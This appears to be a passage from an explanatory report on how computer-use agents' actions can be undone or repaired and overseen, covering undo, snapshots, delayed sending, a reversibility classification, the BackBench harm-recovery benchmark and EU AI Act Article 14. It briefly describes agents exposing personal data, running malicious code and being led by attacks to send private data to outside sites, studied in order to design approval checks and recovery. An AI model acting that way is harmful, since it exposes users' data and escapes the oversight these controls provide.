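*PrecogUI* (2026), which describes an agent that checks actions before taking them, distinguishes between going back through the interface, restarting the task, and restoring a saved state of the device. The agent stores a screenshot before each action, which helps to diagnose an error but can't restore the device to its earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still could reverse effects outside the agent.

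**Application undo** is the simplest method. It includes the undo command, the recycle bin, a document's version history and the browser's option to reopen a closed tab. How much it restores can vary in ways neither the user nor the agent would expect. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in plain text fields was fully restored in Chromium and Firefox but lost in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

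**Snapshots** save a file, or a whole virtual computer, before the agent changes it. They can reverse mistakes that the application has no command to undo, but restoring a snapshot also removes any changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file and got the same result for each of four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
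|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| A colleague changes another paragraph | Edit undone, colleague's work lost | Edit stays, colleague's work kept | Edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague changes the same line | Edit undone, colleague's work lost | Edit stays, colleague's work kept | Edit stays, colleague's work kept |

The first method always restores the original file, so a test that only compared the file before and after would count it as a complete success. The other two sometimes leave the agent's edit in place for a person to sort out, which is safer. All three methods work only if the program saved a copy of the file before the edit. In the experiment, the program did not apply the edit if it couldn't save a copy.

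**Delayed sending** holds an action for a while before it takes effect. Gmail can hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds. That is long enough for a person who notices a typo right after pressing "Send", but an agent as fast as GPT-6 Astra will have taken six more actions by then, and a user who is busy elsewhere may not have checked. For agents, a delay of an hour or until the user's next review would be more useful. Unlike an approval prompt, a delay lets the agent keep working. The message still goes out if nobody reviews it, so this method suits messages that are probably fine.

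**Compensating actions** counteract effects that can't be erased. For example, the agent cancels a mistaken room booking, returns goods or sends a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as both returning to a saved state and compensating for whatever has already taken effect outside it. Compensating takes a further series of clicks, which can also go wrong. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six tests of reversible changes. The two comparison agents had no restore function and succeeded in none of their eight tests.

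### Which screen actions are reversible

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. They developed the classes mainly for agents that call software functions, but the classes also fit clicks. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Examples on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Scrolling, zooming in, opening a menu |
| Restorable | A full record of the earlier state, permission to put it back, and no outsider who has seen or used the change | Renaming a file, editing a private document with version history |
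| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with free cancellation, ordering goods that the shop takes back |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing a password or access rights, closing a tab with unsaved text |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a message to someone outside, making a non-refundable payment, deleting the only copy of a file |

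An action's class depends more on its circumstances than on its name. Deleting a file is irreversible unless there is a backup to restore it from. A booking moves from compensable to irreversible when the cancellation deadline passes. An edit to a private document stops being restorable once an outsider has read the new version, because the reader still knows what it said after the old text is restored.

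People also judge the same action differently. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings with the help of an AI system and agreed with only 75. He rated 67 actions as harder to reverse and six as easier. Many of the differences arose from assumptions, such as whether anyone outside might have noticed the change.

Even the first class needs care, because opening a web page can send private data to whoever runs the site through the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Requiring approval only when an agent changed something would have caught 18 of them. Also requiring it before an agent contacted an unapproved site after reading data would have caught all 29, with only nine more prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and the replay couldn't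 test how users would have answered the prompts.

An interface can show users which actions can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an "Undo" button beside every reversible action. Where undo is impossible, the interface should make that clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email. Before the user starts a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can reverse.

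### When the agent repairs the damage

Some damage takes more than one click to repair, and the agent may be the fastest at repairing it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench to test this. It contains 50 tasks on a Linux desktop, each of which begins after an agent has caused harm, for example by exposing personal data or running malicious code. Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50.

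In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting channel. A good recovery means deleting the message, checking who still has access to the file, sharing it in the right place and telling the people affected. These steps can't undo the exposure if colleagues have already read the data.

To find out what people value in a recovery, the researchers collected 1,130 judgments from 230 people with programming skills. For each judgment, a participant read two written plans for a described situation, rated both on eight qualities, and chose the one they would want the agent to carry out. The situations were separate from the BackBench tasks.

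They preferred fast plans that stuck to the problem. Each extra point for speed on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and each extra point for focus raised them by about 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by about 27% if the other ratings stayed the same. Priorities varied with the situation; for instance, communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health support.

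Individual judgments differed widely. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in priorities, though careless answers could also lower agreement. Either way, a recovery plan that suits the average person will often be wrong for a particular user.

They then trained a small model on these judgments to pick the best of ten recovery plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thirty other people watched videos of pairs of recovery attempts on BackBench. From their choices, the researchers estimated that people would prefer an attempt that used a selected plan over one by the unassisted agent 67% of the time. The estimate was 61% when a general model chose the plan using written criteria. The advantage was greatest with the 15-step limit, where a poor plan leaves little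 room to recover.

These results only compare attempts with each other, so they don't show how often an attempt repaired the harm. People could prefer the better of two failures. The agent was also told what had gone wrong, but in practice someone has to notice the problem first. Newer models may need less help with planning.

The preference for quick, narrow plans can leave problems unresolved. Deleting the chat message quickly is right, but a plan that stops there doesn't establish whether anyone downloaded the file. The low agreement Li and colleagues found is a reason to let the user choose. The agent could contain the damage immediately and then present two or three plans for the rest, which would also let the user refuse a repair that might make things worse.

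### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of these controls compulsory, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. One group covers systems for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. The Act exempts some of these systems if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task and don't profile people. The other group covers regulated products, such as certain machines and medical devices, and AI components that keep such products safe.

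An agent that books a holiday normally belongs to neither group. The same agent could become high-risk if an employer used it to filter job applications, and the employer could then take on the provider's legal duties.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

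- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list closely resembles the four requirements of Passi and Singh. It doesn't require approval of every action or set a time limit for stopping the system. The phrase "safe state" matters for agents, because a button that stops one halfway through switching a booking between two hotels would arguably not satisfy it. Outputs are also hard to reverse when an agent sends messages, unless the system delays them or asks first.

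These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Storage, delay and review time

A complete record takes up space. If each screenshot takes one megabyte, a long run of 316 actions produces about 316 megabytes, and ten such runs a day add up to nearly 580 gigabytes in six months. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least that long, although it doesn't require screenshots. Snapshots of a whole computer take up even more space, unless the software stores only what has changed.

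Stored screenshots may be a bigger problem for privacy than for disk space, because an archive of everything that was on the screen is valuable to attackers. A program could keep every screenshot until the user has reviewed the run, then delete all but those that show consequential actions.

Checking and reversibility also slow the work down. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent working directly, partly because verification required additional model calls. Holding back a message delays the reply, and holding back a booking risks losing the room or the price. Booking at a refundable rate avoids that risk and lets the user cancel later, but it often costs more.

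The human attention needed for checking is the hardest requirement to reduce. With the improved display, people spent an average of 221 seconds judging each answer and were still wrong almost a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5 needed less time than that for the average short desktop task, though the tasks differ. At 221 seconds each, reviewing ten results a day would take a user about 37 minutes.

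A user with limited time can first check the actions that will soon become hard to undo. A booking needs checking before the free cancellation period ends, and a delayed email before it goes out, so the agent's report should put these deadlines at the top. A renamed file can wait until someone can't find it, because it can still be renamed back then.
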